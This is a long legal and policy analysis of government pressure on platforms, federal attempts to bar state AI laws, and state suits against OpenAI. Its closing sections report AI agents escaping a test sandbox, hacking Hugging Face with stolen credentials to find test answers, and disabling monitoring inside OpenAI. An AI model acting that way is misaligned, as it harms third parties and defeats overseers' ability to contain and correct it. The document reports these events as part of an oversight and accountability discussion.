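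But Facebook's correspondence supports part of the plaintiffs' account. Alito quoted an executive's explanation of why the company had removed posts suggesting that the virus came from a laboratory: "Because we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more". Most likely, Facebook already wanted to limit false claims about the pandemic and went further because of the White House. The FBI and the Department of Energy later leaned towards the laboratory theory.

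### Why the plaintiffs lost

The Court held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, so it did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order is likely to remedy. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order covering future conduct, they also had to show that the injury was likely to recur.

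The justices required a plaintiff to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on that topic. Jill Hines, a health activist in Louisiana, came closest, but Facebook had begun reducing the reach of her pages in October 2020, before the White House was in contact with the company. By August 2022, when she joined the suit, officials' messages about COVID-19 had "slowed to a trickle".

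Pressure that succeeds quickly is harder to challenge in court than pressure that continues, because a user seeking an order against officials must show that it would remedy the injury. Suppose a platform tightens its rules because of a threat and the official then stops writing to it. The justices accepted that a user's injury might still be traceable to the White House, but an order against the officials would not make the platform change its rules back, so the user could not obtain one. A claim for damages would not need proof of future harm, but federal courts rarely let people claim damages from federal officials for violating their right to free speech.

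The record ran to more than 26,000 pages, and neither lower court had traced any single removal to a request. The majority was reasonably concerned that a looser test would let almost any user ask a judge to supervise every conversation between the government and a platform. Even so, Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that challenging "backdoor censorship just got a lot harder". Rhode Island's commission and Sheriff Dart had named their targets in letters, which made cause and effect easy to prove. Officials who speak in general terms to many companies leave much weaker evidence, and users can obtain it only by suing.

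### Pressure under the second Trump administration

On the day he returned to office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order condemning the Biden administration's pressure on platforms. That October, his attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, from its App Store after the Justice Department demanded it. Less than two weeks later, Bondi said Facebook had taken down a Chicago group for tracking agents after "outreach" from her department.

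Officials said that the app put agents in danger and that the gunman in a September attack on an immigration office in Dallas had searched for similar apps. Apple cited safety information from law enforcement. The danger may have been real, but no court had found the app unlawful, and the First Amendment generally protects people who report where police are working. The Justice Department was also suing Apple under antitrust law at the time, so the company had reason to avoid another dispute with it.

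ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, sued in December 2025. The causal link between government pressure and the harm to him is much clearer than it was for the *Murthy* plaintiffs, because the attorney general publicly took credit for the removal. He may still have to show that an order against the government would lead Apple to restore the app.

In March 2026, the administration settled the case against its predecessor. The Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026) sets out the terms. The Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA may not threaten five platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, but they may still give the companies information and say that a post is wrong. The agreement does not bind the Justice Department or the White House, which had sent the harshest messages. According to Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing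 federal pressure on social media*, it lasts ten years and covers only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the official accounts of the two states.

Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden 'Settlement' Is A Fake Victory* calls the agreement a win manufactured after a clear loss in court. The two sides had little left to dispute, since one plaintiff, Jay Bhattacharya, had become head of the National Institutes of Health under Trump. The *Washington Post*'s editorial board thought future plaintiffs could use the agreement against the government, but it is weak as a precedent because no court has ruled on whether the conduct in *Murthy* was legal.

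### The defence, the objection and disclosure

Some of these contacts were useful. Free Press, a media advocacy group, argues that officials should be able to give platforms facts about foreign interference, election integrity, national security and the encouragement of violence. The FBI may know that a foreign intelligence service runs a Facebook account, and Facebook may be unable to discover this on its own. A post with the wrong election date does its damage within hours, long before a court could act. In early 2020, Facebook itself approached the CDC for reliable information about the virus, and companies later asked the agency to check specific claims.

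Information that governments share with platforms can still lead to bad decisions. Shortly before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms that Russia might leak hacked material. Several then suppressed a newspaper report about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, because they believed it came from such a leak, although the laptop was genuine.

Informal pressure can take effect before harm occurs, and it sometimes involves experts. But users cannot know its standards in advance, and there is often no public record. A person whose post disappears cannot appeal to the official who complained. The free-speech group FIRE objected to the "urgent, uncompromising demands" in the *Missouri* case. Informal pressure can also restrict much more than its purpose requires. Adults in Rhode Island lost access to books that the commission wanted to keep from children, and Backpage's customers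 lost the means to pay for lawful advertisements.

One proposed remedy is to make officials publish their requests to platforms. A useful register would show who made each request, when, which post or rule it concerned, and what the platform did. Users could then prove the link between a request and a platform's action, which the *Murthy* plaintiffs could not. Officials would need to delay publication where it would expose a criminal investigation or an intelligence source, and some would avoid the register by telephoning instead of writing. A separate duty on platforms to notify affected users would reveal some of those calls. Google has published counts of government removal requests since 2010, but users cannot learn from these why their own posts were removed.

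Disclosure would restrain officials less when they are proud of what they asked for. Bondi herself announced what she had demanded of Apple. In such cases a user needs a court willing to act on the information, and companies that object to the voluntary federal review of AI models would need one too.

### Whether the First Amendment explains the pressure

The First Amendment rules out much civil regulation of online content. Congress could not simply ban false statements about vaccines, because the Supreme Court has held that falsehood alone does not remove constitutional protection. The ABA Journal's *States can't regulate social media platforms to achieve 'speech nirvana'* reports that a 2024 ruling on platforms' own expression also prevents states from rebalancing what platforms show. Officials could therefore ask platforms to remove lawful posts even when they could not require removal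 by law.

But apart from Dart, there is little sign that officials chose pressure *because* a rule was unavailable. White House officials did not give that reason in any known message. Rhode Island could prosecute sellers of obscene books, and the commission's lists made such prosecutions largely unnecessary. The state's attorney general conceded, however, that several listed books were not legally obscene, so the lists also covered books whose sellers the state could not prosecute for obscenity. Rhode Island seems to have preferred the lists as an easier tool, and the constitutional limit on prosecution made them more attractive.

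In a roughly comparable European case, an official used informal pressure even though he had formal powers available. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators binding powers over how large platforms handle illegal content and other risks, including powers to investigate and impose large fines. Yet in August 2024 Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the act, published a letter warning Elon Musk about harmful content hours before Musk interviewed Trump on X. The European Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter with his colleagues.

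## Attempts to bar state AI laws, and the exception for criminal penalties

Section 230 and the First Amendment already limited what states could do when they tried to regulate online platforms. For AI, Congress spent much of 2025 debating whether to create a new limit. One of the bills it considered would have barred states from regulating AI through civil law but still let them use criminal law. No nationwide bar has taken effect, so we can infer what the bill would have encouraged legislatures to do, but we can't know what they would have done.

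### The House text and the Senate text

On 22 May 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass *HR 1*, a budget bill of more than a thousand pages. A short clause in the bill would have barred state and local governments from enforcing, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The term "automated decision systems" covered software that turns data into a score or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. Haykel (2025) therefore thought the bar might reach social media algorithms and parts of state privacy laws, in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

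The House text made two main exceptions. The first covered laws that help companies deploy AI and general laws that treat AI like comparable software. The second covered any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". The committee that drafted the clause did not exempt criminal laws at first. Lawmakers added that exemption after a backlash over AI-generated pornography, according to Branch's *Stop AI Preemption*, a briefing for the consumer group Public Citizen.

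Two weeks after the House vote, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version, which Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces in full. Its ban on state AI laws used almost the same words as the House version but applied only to states that wanted federal broadband money, and it had no exemption for criminal penalties.

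Senate procedure helps explain why the proposed moratorium was tied to broadband grants. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but any senator can challenge a provision whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other purpose (Frazier and Thierer, 2025, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*). A condition on a grant was less open to that challenge than a direct order to the states, so the Senate used money ("treasure" in Hood's scheme) where it had trouble using legal power ("authority").

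### One duty with two possible penalties

Suppose a state requires developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, to publish a plan for preventing disasters, with a civil fine of up to $1 million for companies that don't. Under the House text, the state could not have enforced this law for ten years, because the law regulates AI models, does nothing to help companies deploy them, and imposes a documentation requirement on AI alone.

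If the legislature had kept the same duty but made it a misdemeanour to break it knowingly, the law would have carried a criminal penalty. On a plain reading of the House text, the state could then have enforced it from the first day.

| State law | House text, May 2025 | Senate text, 5 June | Senate text, revised 25 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan, civil fine | Barred | Barred if the state takes the money | Barred if the state takes the money |
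| Safety plan, criminal penalty | Allowed | Barred if the state takes the money | Barred if the state takes the money |
| General criminal law against fraud | Allowed | Disputed | Allowed |

The dispute in the last row arose because Cruz's first text joined its exceptions with "and", which seemed to require a law to meet all of them, as Brody (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium Could Gut State Tax Revenues*. A fraud statute would have qualified only if it treated AI like other software and its main purpose was to promote AI, and no fraud statute has that purpose. Brody warned that swindlers could escape state prosecution by using a chatbot. On 25 June Cruz's office inserted an "or", which seemed to exempt general criminal laws but not laws creating crimes specific to AI.

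The House text therefore gave a legislature a simple reason to prefer criminal law. It set no minimum penalty and did not require a legislature to justify choosing a criminal one, so a modest criminal fine on the company might have been enough to qualify for the exception. Such a law need not have been very crude, since developers would have known their duty in advance and prosecutors could have acted before anyone was harmed, by charging a company that failed to publish its plan. But it would have been harder to enforce than a civil law, because a prosecutor generally has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt and often has to show what somebody knew. That is manageable when a company publishes nothing, but much harder when it publishes a vague or careless plan, and a district attorney's office is unlikely to employ people who can tell such a plan from an adequate one.

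The exemption can be read more narrowly. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a committee spokesperson told the privacy association that the change was meant to protect the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material and keep criminal penalties for AI abuses. On this account, Congress wanted to exempt laws against recognisable crimes committed with AI, not reporting duties backed by a small criminal fine. A judge who gave weight to that purpose might have treated such a fine as an evasion, since otherwise any state could escape the bar by adding one to its law. But the exemption covers "any provision", and courts often resolve doubts about preemption in favour of the states.

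The other narrow reading depends on the phrase "to the extent that", which may mean that a state could bring criminal charges under such a provision but could not also collect civil fines or let victims sue. Senator Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, took a similar view of the laws on sexual deepfakes in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, expecting criminal penalties to survive but victims to lose their right to sue. This reading would have made the exemption less attractive to a legislature but more distorting, because prosecution would have been the only way left to enforce an AI rule.

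### Congress refuses, and the White House tries other means

Senators then argued about how much money was at stake. Cruz's committee said the bar would bind a state "if-and only if" it chose to take money from a new $500 million fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. Cantwell argued in an analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee that the text would freeze the whole $42.45 billion broadband programme until states certified that they were complying. Under her reading, a state would have found it much harder to refuse the money and keep its AI laws.

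On 29 June Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the bar, announced a compromise with Cruz. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that it shortened the bar to five years and let states regulate children's safety online and the use of artists' likenesses. The deal collapsed about a day later, when Blackburn turned against it. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) quotes her earlier warning that the provision could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar from the bill.

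On 20 November, Republicans tried again to bar state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. They had not published their text when *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) predicted that the attempt would probably fail. Congress passed the defence bill in December without the provision.

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December that targets state AI laws indirectly, since an order cannot cancel a state law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that it created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". A challenged law remains in effect until the task force persuades a judge that it is invalid on some existing ground, such as interference with interstate commerce.

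The order looks more like substitution than anything the states did in this period. Congress had twice refused to bar state AI laws, and the White House then pursued the same aim through lawsuits and money. The idea of using funding predated the order, however. Cruz had already tied the bar to broadband grants before the Senate's vote, and in July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended steering funds away from states with burdensome AI rules. The administration probably wanted several tools at once and relied more on the remaining ones after Congress refused. It may also have used informal pressure. An analyst told a Tennessee advisory council that sponsors had cut back a state AI safety bill after the White House reviewed it, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*.

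In June 2026 two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Obernolte, a California Republican, had defended the 2025 bar, while Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had attacked it as "blanket immunity" for technology companies. In return, developers of frontier models would have to prepare risk plans before releasing them, and employees who report dangers would get legal protection, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the bill the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. As of early December 2026 it has not become law, and states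 remain free to pass and enforce AI laws, subject to the Constitution and any court rulings the task force wins.

### The civil laws that survived

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law is much milder than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 and which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

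New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while Congress was still debating whether to bar state AI laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it about a week after Trump's December order, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York State Senate's *A. 9449* defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, and names the Department of Financial Services as the responsible agency.

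Illinois's SB 315 contains similar duties and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. According to CSIS, early versions of the New York law and a July 2025 version of the California one also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement from both. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that Connecticut has since adopted a law on frontier developers.

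Haykel warned in June 2025 that both the House and Senate texts would curb laws such as the RAISE Act. States passed such laws anyway and enforced them with civil penalties. This is weakly consistent with the substitution hypothesis, because a legislature that can still use civil fines does not need criminal penalties. Legislators may also not have expected the bar to pass.

### The arguments for and against preemption

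Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, nearly all of them in the states. They argued that a company should not have to satisfy fifty sets of rules, and that general laws would still cover many harms. They cited the New York bill and a similar one in Illinois, each of which would have required its own reports and audits, at a cost that smaller laboratories would feel most. Obernolte said that state legislators feel "a creative ownership" of their own laws and had obstructed a federal privacy law for that reason. He argued that Congress needed to act on AI before the same thing happened.

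The frontier laws that passed place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the worry about small companies does not fit them. The laws are also very similar. CSIS found that all of them require developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, observes that most of the thousand bills will never pass and that the laws now in force place no significant burden on developers. But one state's rule can still affect the whole country, because a company trains one model for all its customers. The audit that Illinois requires will in practice cover the product that people use in Texas.

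Bullock objects to the 2025 bar mainly because it would have replaced a very wide range of state laws with nothing. Defenders cite the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating air fares and put no federal price controls in their place. But that act covered only "rates, routes, or services", and states kept their rules on airport zoning, pilots' licences and lost luggage. Congress also passed it after decades of experience with air travel. Bullock compares the AI bar to a ban on state electricity rules a few years after the first homes had power, when nobody could have known which rules would matter.

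Bullock accepts that the federal government should lead on frontier models, because their market is national, and proposes that Congress displace state law only where it sets a federal rule on the same subject. Center for American Progress (2025) would let states go beyond any federal minimum, which protects state experiments but does not give companies uniform rules. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from a16z, an investment firm with money in AI companies, would leave the national market to Congress and have states police harmful uses such as fraud and other crimes. The House text would have produced a similar division, except that Congress had written no rules for the national market.

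A bare moratorium might also have failed in court. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. A piece in the Yale Journal on Regulation explains how the AI bar could break this rule, since it restricted what states could enforce and imposed no duty on any developer. But the Court accepted the airline act in the same case, reasoning that it gave airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules, and judges could have read the AI bar in the same way.

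The case for a single national rule on developing frontier models is fairly strong, provided that Congress writes one. The June 2026 bill is at least an attempt to do so. The 2025 texts included no such rule, and they would have blocked many state laws on hiring, elections and deepfakes that have little to do with training models.

### Tennessee's felony bill

In December 2025 Tennessee state senator Becky Massey introduced SB 1493, which would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to do certain things, such as encourage suicide. The offense would have been Class A, which in Tennessee carries at least 15 years in prison. But National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) points out that the list also included simulating a human being and providing emotional support, which nearly every popular chatbot does. The bill would also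 have let an injured person sue for $150,000 in place of proven losses.

On 23 April 2026, legislators replaced the bill's whole text with an order for a study of AI, due by 31 January 2027, according to Legilist's *SB 1493* (2026). The governor signed the amended bill into law on 22 May, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026).

The lawsuits by families whose children had harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots are a more likely cause of the bill than the criminal-penalty exemption. The bill was not a direct response to the exemption, since Tennessee was free to use civil fines. The Senate had removed the moratorium from the federal budget bill five months before Massey introduced the Tennessee bill. The children's deaths also helped prompt the state actions against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

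Companies could have responded to a law like SB 1493 only by withdrawing their chatbots from Tennessee or changing them nationwide, the kind of disruption that supporters of preemption wanted to prevent. Yet the House text, which exempted criminal penalties, would have let Tennessee prosecute developers under such a law while stopping California from fining a developer for not publishing a safety plan.

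## Florida and California against OpenAI: criminal investigation and public nuisance suits

Tennessee's legislators backed away from creating a new felony for AI developers, but prosecutors can try to charge developers under existing criminal law. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a mass shooting. Florida filed a civil suit against the company in June, and California sued it in November over AI agents that had broken into another firm's computers. Both suits rely on long-established consumer protection and public nuisance law.

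### The Florida State University shooting

Prosecutors charged a student with killing two people and injuring six in a shooting at Florida State University in Tallahassee on 17 April 2025. On 9 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation into OpenAI, saying its activities had "facilitated" the shooting (Fabbro, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). He announced a criminal investigation on 21 April, after prosecutors had reviewed the accused student's conversations with ChatGPT. The state alleges that the chatbot gave him specific tactical advice on weapons, timing and location (Law360, *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*, 2026). OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage the attack.

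Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier says that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". But ChatGPT is not a legal person, and even a person would not be guilty just for giving useful help. Florida's standard jury instructions require that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen. A shopkeeper is not an accomplice merely because a customer commits a crime with a gun he sold, but he may be one if he knew the plan and picked out a better gun for it.

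Courts usually look for an employee or agent who had the required intent while working for the company, and attribute that intent to the company. Uthmeier did not say in his announcement that anyone at OpenAI took part in the conversations or read them before the shooting. Some courts have let prosecutors combine what several employees knew. This could establish that OpenAI knew about a danger, which is different from wanting students to be shot.

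Prosecutors might argue instead that OpenAI knew its product would help some violent users and sold it anyway. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a suit by relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The platforms being sued knew that the group's supporters used their services, but they had not consciously helped with the attack. That was a civil case under a federal statute, so it does not bind Florida's criminal courts, though the justices drew on the same long-standing principles about aiding a crime. Florida could try to distinguish the case because ChatGPT allegedly answered the gunman's questions, whereas Twitter only carried the group's posts.

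The state's subpoena suggests that prosecutors are looking for people whose knowledge they could attribute to the company. Prosecutors requested OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also requested organisation charts and lists of the employees working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. These records could show who decided when to report a dangerous user and what those people had been warned about.

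Manslaughter by culpable negligence would be easier to prove than murder, because it requires reckless disregard for human life but no intent to kill. Companies have been convicted of comparable crimes. In 2020 the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after a worn hook on one of its power lines started a wildfire. Investigators in that case had the hook as physical evidence, whereas prosecutors of OpenAI would have to identify a missing safeguard and show that leaving it out was reckless and that it would probably have prevented the shooting. Prosecutors have not announced any charges.

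### The civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida had an easier case to make in civil court, where a state generally has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not. On 1 June it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists the types of claim in the suit's ten counts: violations of the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and, against OpenAI alone, fraudulent misrepresentation. Strict liability means that a company must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Florida included the university shooting in this suit too, so it can bring the shooting before a judge without having to prove criminal intent.

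The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made minors addicted. It also alleges that the chatbot weakened users' critical thinking skills, a harm that would be much harder to prove or to value in money. The state wants Altman held personally liable because, it alleges, he directed the product's design and safety policies and chose which features to release. A chief executive may see a fine on the company as a cost of doing business, since it falls on shareholders, but Altman would find it harder to see a judgment against himself that way.

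Florida seeks damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The total penalty would depend on what a judge counts as a violation. Florida says in its complaint that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If the judge counted one violation for each of 50,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million, and counting each conversation would make it much higher. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* reports that Uthmeier has threatened penalties in the billions.

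The advertising claims look the most secure. The complaint reproduces advertisements in which OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and promoted it for help with farming, car repairs and health care, allegedly without disclosing that it makes mistakes. These are OpenAI's own statements about its product, so Section 230 has little bearing on them.

Claims about what ChatGPT told its users are less certain. Section 230 is a poor fit here too, because OpenAI's software wrote the answers. The First Amendment may be a better defence, and OpenAI has raised it in a suit by a woman whose husband died in the university shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In May 2025, another federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output is speech. That suit later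 settled, so the question remains open.

OpenAI first tried to have a federal court hear Florida's suit. Part of the state's case rests on a federal law about children's online privacy, although the complaint disclaims any federal claim. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the judge found that the court had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a breach of federal law, and that "complete preemption" did not apply. Under that rare doctrine, federal law governs a subject so thoroughly that a state claim is treated as a federal one. OpenAI may still argue ordinary preemption before the state judge, meaning that federal law displaces some of Florida's claims.

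### A Florida bill that had failed in March

Florida's legislature had already tried to write civil rules for chatbots. Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" in December 2025. The state Senate passed a version requiring a parent's consent before a minor could open an account with a companion chatbot, but the House did not pass it before the regular session ended in March 2026. House leaders preferred to leave the subject to the federal government. Uthmeier announced his first investigation less than a month after the session ended.

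The dates therefore fit the idea that Florida used lawsuits and a criminal investigation in place of a missing statute, and the civil suit shares the bill's aim of giving parents more control. But Uthmeier did not give the bill's failure as his reason. His announcement of the criminal investigation mentions only the prosecutors' review of the chat logs, and the complaint's statement of its aims cites consumer law and the danger to Floridians. The criminal investigation also has a different aim from the bill, since parental consent rules would not have affected an adult planning a shooting.

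Two other explanations are at least as good. The chat logs were alarming enough to prompt an investigation under almost any set of rules. Uthmeier, whom DeSantis had appointed, was also running for a full term in November 2026, and a fight with a famous company over children's safety could help his campaign. Florida was also still able to pass some AI laws. In March DeSantis signed one that increased the penalty for AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

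### The request to stop model development

On 28 September Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case is awaiting trial. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the state wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails. It also wants the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, end the collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent, and limit the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person.

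Much of the motion's evidence dates from after the suit was filed. It cites the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, described below, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, and attempts to hack US government websites. In its boldest argument, the motion draws on Altman's statements in favour of slowing down and says the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

That is clever, but a company can sincerely want a rule that slows every developer and still object to an order that slows only itself. The motion also fits poorly with the lawsuit, which Florida filed in June over what ChatGPT told consumers and what OpenAI told them about ChatGPT. A judge may well ask what training unreleased models in California has to do with unfair trade in Florida. The judge may also ask exactly what counts as an independent guardrail, since a company that disobeys an injunction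 can be punished for contempt of court. The requests about minors and children's data are closer to the original claims and easier to obey.

The court has not granted the injunction. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in a technology policy database, lists the motion as under deliberation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

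California's suit instead concerns the danger from models that OpenAI had not yet released. In July 2026, the company was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and it ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no route to the open internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which relies mostly on OpenAI's account, the models found a flaw in an internal service, reached a machine with internet access, and reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to the tests.

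The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were getting out. The complaint also describes other incidents found since, including access to a foreign government's health database and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level control of critical systems inside OpenAI.

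Other states had acted before California sued. A group of states subpoenaed OpenAI in June, before the July attack. In August the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's and including Florida's, wrote to the company. The Iowa Attorney General says they asked it to preserve documents, protect whistleblowers and "immediately cease and desist" from the tests that led to the hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly. The letter was not legally binding, but every signatory could sue. Alabama opened an investigation later that month.

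California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, stating in the complaint that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

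The complaint's introduction does not specify how serious the 80-odd episodes were or what counted as losing control. Some reached outside companies, but others may have been brief and harmless. Florida's motion cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, a figure that presumably includes much smaller departures from instructions. Neither figure can show whether the problem is getting worse until somebody publishes a list of the incidents based on a common definition.

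California says it asked for such a list and did not get it. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and has published detailed technical and independent reports. Both accounts can be true, because a company can publish a great deal about the incidents it chooses to discuss and still withhold the full list. The suit gives California a stronger way to obtain the list, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over relevant documents and penalise it for refusing. Judges used the same power to make tobacco companies release many of their files.

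### What California asks for, and OpenAI's reply

The complaint accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested models under strict control while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. The complaint also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state also seeks civil penalties.

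OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since the attack and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The complaint's evidence partly supports his claim that OpenAI was singled out, because California learned of many of the problems from the company itself. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In November it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

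The reply is a weak defence to liability. American judges have recognised since at least 1932 that an entire industry can be careless. That year, a court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, even though few of their competitors carried them. California also alleges failures particular to OpenAI, such as missing the escape until Hugging Face reported it. But Pusateri's objection identifies a drawback of suing. A laboratory that investigates its failures and publishes them gives an attorney general material for a lawsuit, so keeping quiet is safer. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, which did not show that other developers had none. Lawsuits will discourage disclosure unless a law makes every developer report the same things.

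### Why California did not rely on SB 53

California already had such a law, its 2025 frontier-model statute SB 53, but the law did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, mostly those that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to bring it out.

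That last exclusion is debatable, because OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking but nobody asked the models to leave the sandbox or attack another company. The agents that disabled monitoring during ordinary work inside OpenAI seem even closer to what the statute describes. Even if SB 53 applied, a company could meet its reporting duty just by sending a notice to the state's emergency office on time, however badly it had built its sandbox.

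Other parts of SB 53 are closer to Bonta's allegations. They require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bar them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public. But its title page cites only the unfair competition law and a nuisance provision of the Civil Code, and its introduction does not mention SB 53. The state could perhaps still use a breach of SB 53 to show an "unlawful" business practice under the unfair competition law.

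Remedies probably mattered too. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company worth more than $850 billion, according to Florida's complaint. Penalties under the unfair competition law are only $2,500 per violation, but judges may count one violation for each customer a company misled, and ChatGPT could have millions. More important, the general laws clearly allow a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

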